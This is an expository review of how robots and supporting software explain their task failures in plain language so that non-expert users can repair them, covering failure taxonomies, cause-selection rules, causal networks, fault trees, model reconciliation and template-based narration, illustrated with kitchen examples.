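# Natural-language explanations of robot failures as a guide to human repair

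## What a robot failure explanation is

A robot failure explanation is a short account, in everyday language, of why a robot's task went wrong. The robot, or separate software that reads its records, produces the explanation, usually for someone nearby, such as a homeowner, nurse or warehouse worker. A failure is any outcome that falls short of what the person wanted, whether or not the robot detects it. A repair is anything the person then does so that the task can continue or won't fail again, such as moving an object or changing the plan. Alarms and bare help requests ("bring me the blue part") are not explanations, because they don't give a reason for the failure.

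Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) noted in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* that robots in the field often ran for only a few hours between failures, and that even trained roboticists could not always match a symptom to its cause. A non-expert, meaning a user with no training in robotics or machine learning, has less knowledge to diagnose a failure with.

A robot told to boil water can fail for very different reasons. In one run, it fills the pot at the sink, picks it up and drops it on the way to the stove. The microphone records the drop 36 seconds into the run, and the camera shows the pot standing empty on a countertop. The robot carries on, and eight seconds later it tries to set down the pot, which is no longer in its gripper. The drop is an execution error because the objective and plan were right but a step went wrong.

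In another run, every action succeeds, but the robot sets the full pot on the fourth burner and lights the second. The plan has one step for putting the pot on a stove burner and another for turning on a stove burner, and neither specifies which burner. This is a planning error, because the robot can carry out both steps correctly and still leave the water cold. Both runs come from the dataset that Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) published with *REFLECT*, a system that turns a robot's sensor history into text.

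The last case, the brimming pot, is invented. A person wants two cups of water boiled, but the robot learned the task from demonstrations in which people filled pots to the top. It fills the pot to the brim, sets it on a burner and lights that burner, and the water eventually boils. The robot fully achieves its objective, but the objective is wrong. Liu and colleagues count a boil-water run as a success if the pot is filled with water and stands on a burner that is on, so this run would pass their test.

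### The parts of a robot and its log

Something in or around the robot is at fault in each case, and it helps to have names for the candidates.

| Part | What it does | A fault in it, in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns camera, microphone and touch readings into facts about the scene | The robot takes a colander for the pot |
| Objective | Fixes what the robot is trying to bring about | A full pot instead of two cups |
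| Plan | Puts the steps in order | The step list lights a burner with nothing on it |
| Policy | Maps what the robot senses to what it does, often through a neural network | The gripper closes too high on an unfamiliar handle |
| Controller | Turns a commanded movement into motor signals | The arm overshoots and hits the tap |
| Hardware | Motors, gripper, sensors, battery | A worn finger pad lets the handle slide |
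| Surroundings | Everything outside the robot | Somebody has left a pan on the burner |

Researchers divide this list differently. *RoboFAC* (2025) sorts manipulation failures into task planning, motion planning and execution control, with no separate level for the objective. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) groups together misread instructions and misidentified objects, which lead to a wrong goal. Other groups cover data and interfaces, the match between one robot body and another, and physical execution. It also allows one failure to have a primary and a secondary cause. If a gripper slips although the model predicted the object's motion correctly, the primary cause lies in execution, and a secondary cause may be that nobody accounted for how this gripper makes contact. The dropped pot is similarly ambiguous, because a worn pad, a weak grip or a wet handle would all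 produce the same clatter at 36 seconds.

The person in the kitchen doesn't see any of these parts. *Helping or watching it happen* points out that end users must often infer causes from what the robot visibly does, and that engineers' taxonomies are less useful to them.

The robot has a log that the person lacks, a time-stamped record of sensor readings, internal states, plan steps and actions. Log formats vary, but *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard modeled on the aircraft flight recorder. Its records can include camera frames, sound clips, touch and temperature readings, battery level, text commands and replies, and a code for each decision with the reason behind it. They can also include the position the controller commanded for each motor and the position the motor reached. A gap between the two suggests a problem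 with the controller, the hardware or an obstacle rather than the plan. Winfield and colleagues expected such a log to help robots answer "Why did you just do that?" However, only the robot's clock time and a checksum are compulsory in the draft's list of operational fields. A robot could therefore comply without recording any reasons, and an explanation based on its log would have to get them from another source.

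Much of the recent work relies on large trained models. A language model (LLM) produces text from text. A vision-language model (VLM) produces text from images and text, and learns from huge collections of captioned images, as *VISOR* (2026) describes. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces robot movements from images and an instruction. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) uses the term VLA only for systems that generate control commands directly, and excludes models that only choose from a set of existing skills. This difference affects explanation because a robot that chooses skills leaves a list of named steps in its log, whereas a VLA can go from pixels to motion without a written plan, so that one network covers several rows of the table.

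### From failure to repair

An explanation of a robot's failure is useful only if several steps go right. Someone or something has to detect the failure, a diagnosis has to trace it to a cause, and the explanation has to put that diagnosis into words. The person then has to understand the words and carry out a repair that works. There is evidence of problems at nearly every step. Honig and Oron-Gilad built a similar model of the human side, in which a failure is communicated, perceived, comprehended and then solved, and argued that a bottleneck at any stage can hold up the later ones.

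People can miss a robot's failure even while watching it. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot arm meant to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. In one video it threw away a reusable thermos instead, and 42% of the people who saw it thought the run was a success, even though they had money at stake in the robot's performance. Viewers lost far more confidence in the robot when it fumbled the bottle than when it smoothly threw away the wrong object. The brimming pot is also a smooth failure, and the person may notice only that the water is taking a long time.

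Diagnosis tends to go wrong because the visible failure comes later than its cause. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, had coding agents (LLM-based programs that write and revise a robot's control code) repair their own work in simulation. One task was to hang a wrench on a hook. Agents that received only the outcome of each attempt kept blaming the final reach and rewriting it, and ended at 7% success. The real error was an earlier misjudgment of where the wrench's ring was, and agents given a record of what each step had returned reached 90%. More detail did not always help. When the task was to pack syringes into a container, the final scene already showed the fault, a misplaced syringe, and agents with the outcome alone reached 90%, against 50% for those with the step-by-step record. The study tested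 programs, but a person looking at an empty gripper over a stove faces the same temptation to blame the last thing that happened.

An explanation based on a correct diagnosis can still fail to help a person fix the problem. "The robot could not find the object" may be true, but a listener wouldn't know what to do about it. If the explanation adds that the object is hidden from view, the listener can try moving whatever is in front of it.

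The listener also has to understand the explanation. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave the same written help requests to people playing a browser game in which they had to drive, repair or fetch for a robot. Players who were shown extra information, such as labels, maps or control keys, succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for players who weren't, even though the people who wrote the requests knew what their readers might be missing. The game allowed no follow-up questions, which probably makes the gap larger than it would be in a real kitchen. The wrong-burner example has the same problem. It is accurate to say that the pot is on the fourth burner and the flame is under the second, but a person at the stove doesn't know how the robot numbers burners.

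A repair can also fail because the robot does not act on the correction. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected failed runs from several VLAs, had a VLM write a correction of one or two sentences for each, and ran the robots again in simulation. The researchers checked 50 of the corrections by hand and found that 44 matched the real failure. For three general-purpose VLAs, the correction rescued 12.8% of failed runs, while simply trying again with a different random seed rescued 28.2%. This comparison slightly disadvantages the corrections, which were tested with the seed that had already failed. A better test is to compare them with corrections whose advice the researchers had deliberately reversed. Those rescued 11.8%, so the content of the correction made almost no difference. With these models, even a person who fully understood the failure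 would have achieved little by telling the robot what to do differently.

### Explaining a plan and explaining a failure

"Why did you stop?" and "why this plan and not that one?" sound alike but call for different answers. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) formally distinguished the two questions in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, then tested which explanations help non-experts.

A planning problem Π sets out the actions open to the robot, the states it can be in, and the effects and cost of each action. A planning algorithm takes Π and a required property τ, such as that the plan be sound or optimal, and returns a plan π, a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that leads from the present state to the goal. A plan explanation answers the question "Why π and not π′?", where π′ is a rival plan the user has in mind. It must let the user verify that the algorithm yields π given Π and τ, and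 see either that the algorithm would not yield π′ or that π is at least as good as π′ by some criterion. The user can ask for one at any time, including before the robot has moved.

A failure explanation applies only after an action in the sequence has failed unexpectedly and execution has halted. It must convey the cause well enough for the user to help. In an example from Das and colleagues, a robot reaches the table but does not pick up a drink, and the user asks why. Das and colleagues assume throughout that the algorithm and the plan are sound. In their simulated robot, each action has a status of 0 (active), 1 (completed) or −1 (errored), and a failure is defined as the appearance of a −1.

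The dropped pot fits this definition, provided that the attempt to set down the missing pot returns a −1. The wrong burner does not fit, because every status is 1 and nothing halts, so nothing prompts a failure explanation. A plan explanation would be the right thing to ask for. It could not succeed, because the plan does not reach the goal, but the attempt to justify the plan might expose the mistake. For the brimming pot, a plan explanation would succeed, because filling the pot to the top is correct if the goal is a full pot. The explanation would be useful mainly if it stated that goal clearly enough for the person to object to it.

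Designers of explanation systems cannot tell from the wording of a question alone what kind of answer it needs. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) lists sample questions for a kitchen assistant, including "Why did you choose the apple instead of the pear?" This question is classified as wrong detection, a failure of the robot's perception, although it is worded as a question about alternative plans. A system that justifies the plan when perception failed will lead the person to attempt the wrong repair.

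### Why a person is needed

Software can increasingly repair the failures it diagnoses. Liu and colleagues gave their explanation of the wrong-burner failure to an LLM, which worked out unaided that the robot should turn off burner two and turn on burner four. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the success rate of control programs written by Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, rose from 41% to 81% over two rounds of feedback, compared with 82% for programs written by people. These tests were in simulation and used building blocks made by experts, but the results still weaken the idea that planning and execution errors generally require human help.

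Some repairs are physically beyond the robot. The robot that Das and colleagues simulated had seven actions, including moving, detecting, grasping and placing. Each cause of failure they studied had a remedy that a person could carry out but the robot could not. Ekpo and colleagues give the more extreme example of a robot that cannot replace its own broken LiDAR, the laser sensor it uses to measure distances. The number of repairs that need a person will probably fall as robots get better hands.

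The other reason to involve a person is that only they know what they wanted. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, sorted the failures of two VLAs and concluded that in over 70% of the failing instructions the robot lacked a target or a plan, such as which of several identical bowls was meant. Adjusting its movements could not supply either. Explanation research has been slower to address this problem. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) presents a system that explains unexpected robot behavior and suggests how to recover, but leaves mismatched goals between person and robot to future work. The brimming pot is an example of such a mismatch. No sensor failed, no action returned an error, and the log does not mention the two cups.

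## What counts as the cause of a failure

Many things contributed to the pot ending up empty on a countertop. The grip was too weak for the load, the handle was wet, or the arm moved too fast. The plan had no step for checking that the pot was still there. Somebody had asked for boiled water. If any of these had been different, the pot might not have ended up empty, so each could be called a cause. Nobody would listen to the full list, so an explainer, whether a person or software, has to choose which causes to mention.

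The log that Liu and colleagues published for this run contains several events an explainer could cite. It records the pickup at 00:34, the drop at 00:36, three later moments when the robot was still traveling with nothing in its gripper, and the attempt to set the pot down at 00:44.

### Four rules for choosing

The easiest rule is to name the event closest in time to the failure. Here, that is the robot's attempt at 00:44 to put down a pot it wasn't holding. A program can produce this answer just by reporting the step that returned an error. The answer is true, but a person who relies on it will go to the stove, where there is nothing to fix.

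Another rule picks the first error from which the robot never recovered. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, applied it to 81 failed runs of a simulated household robot. They marked each step that fell short of its expected result, then checked whether the robot corrected the error within its next three attempts or at any later point. They dropped the corrected errors and counted the earliest remaining error that kept the task from finishing as the cause. So if a robot never grasps an object, the failed grasp is the cause, even though a failed placement follows. If it grasps the object on a second try but then fails to place it correctly, the failed placement is the cause.

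Under this rule, the cause of the pot failure is the drop at 00:36, because the robot never went back. People seem able to apply the rule fairly consistently. Three reviewers independently chose the same broad category (planning, navigation or manipulation) in 26 of 30 failed runs, and the same detailed label in 24 of 30 runs in a second sample.

An explainer can also look for the smallest change that would have prevented the failure. *HPFA* (2026), a method for tracing errors in the reasoning of language models, combines this approach with the search for a first error. It defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction could lead to success when everything after it is rerun. For the pot, that might be the pickup at 00:34. Nothing went wrong at that moment, but a firmer grip could have prevented the drop.

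Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the smallest-change rule in *Embodied Turing Machines* to sort the failures of a simulated two-armed robot that runs entirely on written code. They read each failed run from the start, took the first error the robot never recovered from, and classified it by the smallest change that would have prevented it. Errors of perception and contact made up 62% of failures, and gaps or poor design in the code made up 37%. In one run, the robot overlooked a small watch because a fixed size threshold had filtered it out. They classified this as poor code design rather than a perception error because the remedy was to change the threshold.

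They admit that "the labels are judgement", and the dropped pot shows why. They list a slip in the grip as a typical contact error. Yet when a bowl held by its rim kept slipping during fast carries, one line of code limiting the carrying speed stopped the slipping. If a similar line would have kept the pot in the gripper, the cause could be labelled either contact or code. A check for an empty gripper would be about as small a change. It wouldn't have prevented the drop, but it might have saved the task.

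The last rule is to name the cause that the listener can do something about. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that when an arm drifts out of position, a small correction may be enough if the cause is noise in the motors, while a failed motor may mean repairing or replacing the robot. The rule can't be applied without knowing who the listener is. It can also favor a cause that is easy to fix over the one that mattered. For example, a listener can dry a handle, but that won't help if the handle was already dry.

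| Rule | Cause of the dropped pot | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest event in time | The gripper was empty at 00:44 | Put the pot in the gripper |
| First error never recovered from | The pot fell at 00:36 | Retrieve the pot and refill it |
| Smallest change that would have prevented the failure | The arm moved too fast, or the grip was too weak | Limit the speed or tighten the grip |
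| Cause the listener can act on | At home, a wet handle; for a technician, a worn finger pad | Dry the handle; replace the pad |

An explanation can follow more than one rule for what counts as the cause of a failure. The LLM that Liu and colleagues used reported that the gripper was empty at 00:44 and gave the drop at 00:36 as the cause. From that explanation, a person can learn what happened but not how to keep it from happening again.

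The wrong-burner run is harder because the rules don't single out one step. The robot put the pot on the fourth burner at 00:46 and lit the second at 00:49. Neither step was an error by itself, and changing either one would have prevented the failure. When asked for the most relevant moment, the LLM gave 00:49, the later of the two.

Naming a single cause can also be a mistake. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, simulated two robot arms opening a locked door, where one arm has to hold a sprung key turned while the other pushes. In 119 failed attempts, the arms acted at different times and the push was also too weak. Fixing only the timing opened the door in 3 of these, and lowering only the force the lock required opened it in none. Doing both opened it in all 119. The sensors often couldn't reveal the second cause, because when the arm with the key was late,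 nothing the robot had passively recorded showed whether the push would have been strong enough.

In 386 attempts, the lock stayed shut despite correct movements. A diagnoser that named one cause repaired 211 of these within two tries. A policy that first tried the correction matching the visible timing, then both corrections if that failed, repaired 297, as many as a policy that was given the true cause. An explanation such as "the timing was off, and the push may also have been too weak" would therefore be more useful to a person than a confident choice between the two.

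### Searching for the nearest success

In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) turned the smallest-change rule into a procedure for producing contrastive explanations, which explain an event by comparing it with an alternative that did not happen. "Too far to the left" is a contrastive explanation because it implies that a position further right would have worked.

One of their tasks was to drop a 5 cm cube onto another cube so that it stayed there. They described each attempt by the upper cube's sideways offset x and front-to-back offset y, the drop height h, the colors of both cubes, and the outcome. They then simulated 20,000 attempts with random offsets, heights and colors. Randomizing the settings rules out a hidden factor that influences both the setting and the outcome, so if high drops fail more often, the height is causing the extra failures.

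The researchers used software to learn a causal Bayesian network from these trials. Such a network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. Statistical tests produced arrows to the outcome from x, y and h, but not from the colors. The researchers had divided x and y into five intervals each and h into seven, so the outcome's table holds P(success | x, y, h) for 5 × 5 × 7 = 175 combinations.

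After a failure, the program starts a breadth-first search from the combination that matches the failed attempt, checking combinations one change away, then two changes away, and so on. It stops at the first combination with a predicted success above 0.8. The explanation is the difference between that combination and the failed one.

Suppose the robot drops the cube from 5 cm up, 1.5 cm too far to the right, with no front-to-back offset. The network predicts success with probability 0.58. Lowering the drop by one interval, from 4.5–5.9 cm to 3.2–4.5 cm, raises the probability to 0.91. That clears the threshold, so the search stops and the explanation is "The upper cube was stacked too high." Moving the cube to within 0.6 cm of the center would also have cleared the threshold. The explanation the listener gets therefore depends on the order in which the program tries the variables.

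At 0.58, drops like this one succeed more often than they fail. The height made failure more likely, but it may not be what made this cube fall off.

The method also measures the size of a change by counting intervals, which has little to do with how hard the change is for a person to make. In a second task, the robot dropped a ball toward a container and missed. The search identified the ball's sideways position as the cause because correcting it took the fewest changes. A larger container would also have worked, and fetching one is much easier for a person than adjusting where the arm releases the ball.

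Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested the network with 180 stacking trials on each of two real robots. Its predicted success rates matched the observed ones with scores of 71% and 69% for the two robots, and 72% for the ball task. These scores measure how well the simulation carries over to real robots, but not whether the explanations were right or whether anyone could use them. The paper illustrates the explanations only with examples.

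*A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) extended the method to causes several actions back. A cube placed slightly off center may stay put and count as a success, then bring the tower down two cubes later. Looking for the first error would miss that placement, since nothing had failed yet. The network covers several actions, so it can link the placement to the collapse. The researchers also ran the method's search before the robot acted, so that it could correct a risky setting. This cut errors by 97% when stacking one cube and by about 75% when stacking three.

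### Fault trees

A fault tree is an older and simpler tool. It starts from an observed symptom and lists the possible causes beneath it, then the possible causes of each of those. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* lists causes this way for a robot that has grasped a sharp object badly. The arm may have drifted because of motor noise, motor failure or an operator's mistake. The robot may have missed the sharp edge, or something may have been in the way, and poor lighting or a blocked camera could have caused either problem.

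Das and colleagues based the explanations in their user study on fault trees. Software can check each branch of a fault tree against the log and rule out those that don't fit. Engineers can also attach a repair to each branch in advance, so the person gets considered advice.

The software cannot identify a cause that nobody listed. Suppose the tree for the dropped pot includes a weak grip, a worn pad and a fast carry, but not a wet handle. If the handle was wet, the software will either find no match or choose the weak grip, in which case the person will tighten a gripper that was working properly. A branch for unknown causes would help somewhat. Hu and colleagues kept such a class for failures whose records contained no clue to the cause.

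Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro criticize fault trees because people have to define every failure and cause by hand. The system that Das and colleagues trained needed 2,100 labeled time steps to cover six causes, whereas the causal network needs only a record of whether each attempt succeeded. But designers still choose the network's variables, and grease is not one of them, so after a greasy cube slides off, the search can only attribute the failure to the height or the offsets. The method can still miss causes its designers left out, although probably fewer than when people define every cause by hand.

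### What the listener doesn't already know

Choosing a cause for a particular listener requires some idea of what that listener believes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) made this precise for plans. The robot and the person each have a model of the robot's situation, including where things are and what each action requires. The paper's example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck its arms before it drives. The tucking looks pointless to someone who doesn't know this, so the explanation supplies that one fact.

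Let Mᴿ be the robot's model, Mᴴ the person's model, and π* the plan that is optimal under Mᴿ. An explanation is a minimal set of changes to Mᴴ that makes π* optimal under Mᴴ too. It leaves out anything already in both models, so the robot needs to mention that the pot fell to someone who was out of the room, but not to someone who heard it fall.

One difficulty is that the robot has to know Mᴴ. Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues, in *Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs* (2025), had an LLM estimate each user's knowledge from past interactions with a robot that patrols a geriatric ward. In simulated conversations, a newcomer got a long answer about a missed alarm, and a regular user got a short one about another alarm.

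A more serious difficulty for explaining failures is that the robot's model may be wrong. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) notes that the standard setting assumes the robot's model is correct, so an explanation amounts to a request that the human change theirs. When a robot has failed because it overlooked a mug, the robot's model is the one that needs to change.

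Besch and colleagues, in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, addressed both difficulties for a wheelchair-mounted arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. Their system has no full model of the user. It starts from a question, such as why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, and an LLM predicts where the two models differ by searching the robot's records in a fixed order:

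1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Can it in fact perform the action now? If so, there is no real disagreement.
3. Has it located the object in the room?
4. Does an unmet requirement block the action? If not, the system concludes that nobody has trained the robot to do it.

The user can then object. If the robot has not located a green mug and the user insists that there is one on the counter, a VLM looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If the mug still can't be found, the system accepts the user's claim and adds the mug to the robot's model. Similarly, if the model lists the microwave as closed and the user says it is open, the system accepts the correction. People can therefore correct the robot without technical knowledge, but they can also add errors to its model. They can't teach it new kinds of objects or new skills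 this way.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 78.8% of unmet requirements, and it suggested a suitable recovery 78.1% of the time. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's database. For example, the database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea bagganas", which the LLM sometimes misread as an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised the share of unmet requirements explained correctly to 92.4%. A VLM that saw the same images without the robot's models did considerably worse on every test.

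These figures average ratings from one of the researchers and from the language model that wrote the answers. The two raters agreed closely, but neither was independent. The ratings measure whether an answer correctly reported the robot's beliefs, and the researchers left a user study to future work.

The system also answers from the robot's current models rather than its history. If someone asked why the robot couldn't put the pot on the burner, the system would presumably find the unmet requirement and reply that the pot was not in the gripper. This explanation again gives the event closest in time to the failure, and the person would still have to ask where the pot went.

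## Explanations built from plans and policies before language models

A robot's answer to a question such as "Where did the pot go?" needs to come from its own plans or records. Researchers built programs that give such answers years before LLMs could do this. Most of these programs fill in templates, which are ready-made sentences with blanks, such as "I went through the ___ corridor." The words for the blanks come from what the robot already uses to act, such as its map, plan, policy or the instructions it received.

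If one of these sentences is false, the mistake is in the robot's model or the template, and an engineer can track it down. Unlike an LLM, a template program can't add a plausible detail that appears nowhere in the robot's records. But it also can't mention anything its designers didn't provide a word for, and failures often involve things nobody expected.

### Narrating a route

In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) had a mobile robot describe its trips through their university's buildings, where it accompanied visitors and carried objects to offices. They used "verbalization" to mean turning a robot's own experience into language, much as visualization turns data into pictures. They knew of earlier programs that produced commentary on robot soccer games or directions for people to follow, but of no robot that described its own plans and travels in plain English.

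People want different things from such an account, so each narration has three settings. A researcher looking for a bug may want to know every turn the robot took, while someone walking beside it may only want to know how far they have come.

| Setting | What it controls | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | Level 1: map coordinates; level 2: angles, distances and times; level 3: left turns, right turns and straight stretches; level 4: landmarks such as rooms and corridors |
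| Locality | The part of the route | The whole route; one building or floor; the area around one landmark |
| Specificity | The amount of detail | General picture; summary of each floor; detailed narrative of every stretch |

The program works from a map on which people have labeled rooms, corridors, elevators and bridges. Each point has coordinates (x, y, b, z), where x and y give the position, b the building and z the floor. Each connection between two points has a length and a travel time. Given a route and a choice for each setting, the program goes through six steps:

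1. Pick the vocabulary that matches the abstraction setting.
2. Label the points on the route with landmarks from the map.
3. Cut the route down to the part that the locality setting asks for.
4. Divide that part into segments, with more segments for higher specificity.
5. Fill in a template for each segment.
6. Join the results into a narrative.

One of their examples is a trip from Office 3201 on the third floor to Office 7416 on the seventh. At abstraction level 4, the program finds seven segments when describing the whole route in full detail: the starting office, a corridor, the elevator, a bridge, the kitchen, another corridor and the destination. The narration has a clause for each and begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor". Someone who only cares about the seventh floor might choose level 2 and the general picture, which shortens the whole narration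 to "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

To test the program, Rosenthal and colleagues generated narrations of 24 routes under all 36 combinations of settings and counted the words. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and general pictures averaged between 10 and 18. This confirms that the settings change the text, but the researchers did not test whether the narrations answered people's questions.

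They can't answer why the robot was late, even though Rosenthal and colleagues gave that question as a reason for building the system. Veloso (2017) again listed "Why are you late?" among the questions for such a robot. In *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, Selvaraj (2017) explained that the missing part is the reason. A robot's report that it came by Fifth Avenue is a description, which becomes an explanation when the robot adds that this was the shortest path.

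A description can still help someone locate a problem. The robot, CoBot, relies on people to press elevator buttons. If it waited four minutes for help, a narration of the area around the elevator, with times, would show where the delay arose, and the listener could guess the cause. This works only if the narration uses times the robot recorded. The program accepts both planned and completed routes and doesn't distinguish between past and future, and all the test narrations came from plans. If the robot got stuck on the third floor and narrated its plan, it would report reaching Office 7416.

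A person in an office is also unlikely to ask for "level 2, one floor, general picture." *Dynamic generation and refinement of robot verbalization* (Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2016) studied how users ask for different narrations in conversation, and used the data to train a language model, of a kind that predates today's LLMs, to translate requests into the three settings. If somebody heard the short narration above and asked what happened by the elevator, the model would have to set the location to that landmark and probably increase the detail. The user wouldn't need to know that the settings existed. But the model could only choose among narrations the program could already produce, so "Why did it take so long?" would still get a description instead of a reason.

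People had to label the map by hand for each new building, which was a practical obstacle. To reduce this work, Selvaraj trained a neural network to identify, from camera images, which floor CoBot had reached, and the network made no mistakes on a newly collected test set. The narration then depended partly on the network's predictions, which made false statements harder to trace to their source. Selvaraj therefore also worked on explaining each prediction by naming the objects in the parts of the image that most influenced it.

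### Narrating a task plan

*Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience* (Zhu, Perera and colleagues, 2017) extended verbalization from corridor navigation to a humanoid robot's kitchen tasks. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) presents a more general program that can serve many robots and planners because it narrates plans written in PDDL or RDDL, two standard languages for describing planning problems. Designers still have to tag the planning problem with the words the program needs.

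PlanVerb can also give causal explanations. It matches the conditions an action needs with the effects of earlier actions to find which step makes a later one possible. For a plan to boil water, it might explain that the robot picks up the pot in order to fill it. PlanVerb merges actions that involve the same things to keep long plans readable. It also has its own version of the three settings.

In a survey, people could read PlanVerb's descriptions, and the explanations helped them answer questions about the plan. This shows that people understood the plan, but that may not be enough to repair it. A narration of the plan from the wrong-burner run would sound fine to almost anyone, because the burner numbers that reveal the mistake appear only in the record of what the robot did.

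### Turning a policy into rules

A robot that runs on a policy may have no list of steps to report, and the policy may be a neural network that nobody can read. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) developed a way to summarize such policies in sentences. The method works for both hand-written rules and controllers learned by trial and error.

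Designers first write a set of predicates, which are yes/no tests on the robot's state, and attach a phrase to each. For an invented kitchen robot, three predicates might be:

- H: "I am holding the pot"
- S: "I am at the stove"
- L: "the burner is lit"

These allow 2³ = 8 combinations. Suppose records of the robot's behavior show that it sets down the pot whenever H and S are both true, drives to the stove when it is holding the pot somewhere else, and searches for the pot when it isn't holding it.

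A person can now ask, "When do you set down the pot?" The program collects the states in which the robot does this and writes them as a formula, (H ∧ S ∧ L) ∨ (H ∧ S ∧ ¬L), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The burner is lit in one state and unlit in the other, so the program can drop it and shorten the formula to H ∧ S. It then replaces the letters with their phrases and answers, "I set down the pot when I am holding the pot and I am at the stove." For larger formulas, it uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method from circuit design that repeats this merging until no shorter version remains.

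The program reverses the search to answer "What do you do when you are at the stove?" It takes every state in which the robot is at the stove, groups these states by action and simplifies each group. The answer is that the robot sets down the pot if it is holding it, and otherwise looks for it.

For "Why didn't you set down the pot?", the program compares the robot's state at the time with the nearest states in which it would have set it down. If the robot was at the stove with an empty gripper, the only difference is H, and the answer is, "I was not holding the pot." Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro used a similar search for stacking cubes, but they looked for the nearest setting in which the robot would have succeeded, rather than the nearest state in which it would have tried.

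The difference matters for the dropped pot because that robot did try to set the pot down, with an empty gripper. If it always behaved this way, the formula for setting down the pot would shrink to S alone, and the robot would say, "I set down the pot when I am at the stove." That sentence reveals a fault, since the robot never checks whether it is holding anything, but it doesn't explain why the pot fell, because dropping it was not an action the robot chose.

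Hayes and Shah present their method as "facilitating fault diagnosis by non-experts", but their demonstrations show the range of controllers it can handle, not how well people repair robots with it. A non-expert would have to notice that the rule was missing a condition, which is probably harder than spotting a false statement.

The choice of predicates also limits the answers. Suppose the robot won't set down the pot on a burner that has a pan on it, but no predicate covers pans. Two states can then have identical predicate values even though the robot acts differently in them, so no accurate rule is possible. Adding predicates solves this problem, but each new one doubles the number of combinations. Twenty predicates allow more than a million, and even a correct rule may be too long for anyone to follow.

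### Explaining instructions that no robot could follow

Some tasks are impossible from the start because nothing the robot could do would satisfy all of its instructions. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presents a system that helps non-experts find out why. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues, 2015) extends the system to more kinds of conflict.

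The system turns English commands into linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what is true over time. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "at some point". "Don't go to the kitchen" becomes □¬kitchen. For "Visit the kitchen", the system defines a memory m that starts false and becomes permanently true once the robot enters the kitchen. The goal is □◇m, which requires m to be true again and again. Since m stays true after the first visit, one visit is enough.

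Software then tries to construct a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy φₑ ⇒ φₛ, where φₑ describes how the surroundings may behave and φₛ what the robot must do. If no such controller exists, the software looks for a minimal unsynthesizable core, which is a part of φₛ that no controller can satisfy under the assumptions in φₑ, but that becomes achievable if anything is removed from it.

The system can find the core by removing requirements one at a time. Suppose a user says "Don't go to the kitchen," "Visit the kitchen" and "Always activate your camera." If the system removes the ban on the kitchen, the robot can reach its goal, so the ban belongs to the core. If it removes the camera rule, the conflict remains, so that rule is irrelevant. Where possible, the system uses a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

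The result is a set of formulas that would mean little to a non-expert, so the system keeps a generation tree, which records which command produced each formula and why. It follows the tree back from the core, reports that it cannot achieve the subgoal of visiting the kitchen, and identifies the two commands responsible.

The conflict is harder to see in a hospital example. The robot must always have its camera on, but must never have it on in a restricted area. It must also avoid the lounge and start in a central hallway, which is restricted. The system lists all four instructions as causes. The instruction to avoid the lounge is a less obvious cause. The lounge is unrestricted and next to the hallway, so without that instruction the robot could enter it and switch on the camera at the same time. Because the core is minimal, withdrawing any one of the four instructions would resolve the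 conflict. The explanation is therefore also a list of possible repairs, and the user decides which instruction to give up.

Some conflicts depend on what happens around the robot. A robot told "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" can obey both instructions until the person it is following walks into the kitchen. For these cases, Lignos and colleagues built a game in which the user plays the robot and the software controls everything else. When the person being followed enters the kitchen, the game blocks the user from going in and shows which instruction forbids it.

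The analysis covers one goal at a time. In another hospital example, the robot had to carry meals to six patient rooms without entering any public rooms. The system explained only why the robot couldn't deliver to the first patient room. If the other rooms had different obstacles, the user would have to discover them in later rounds.

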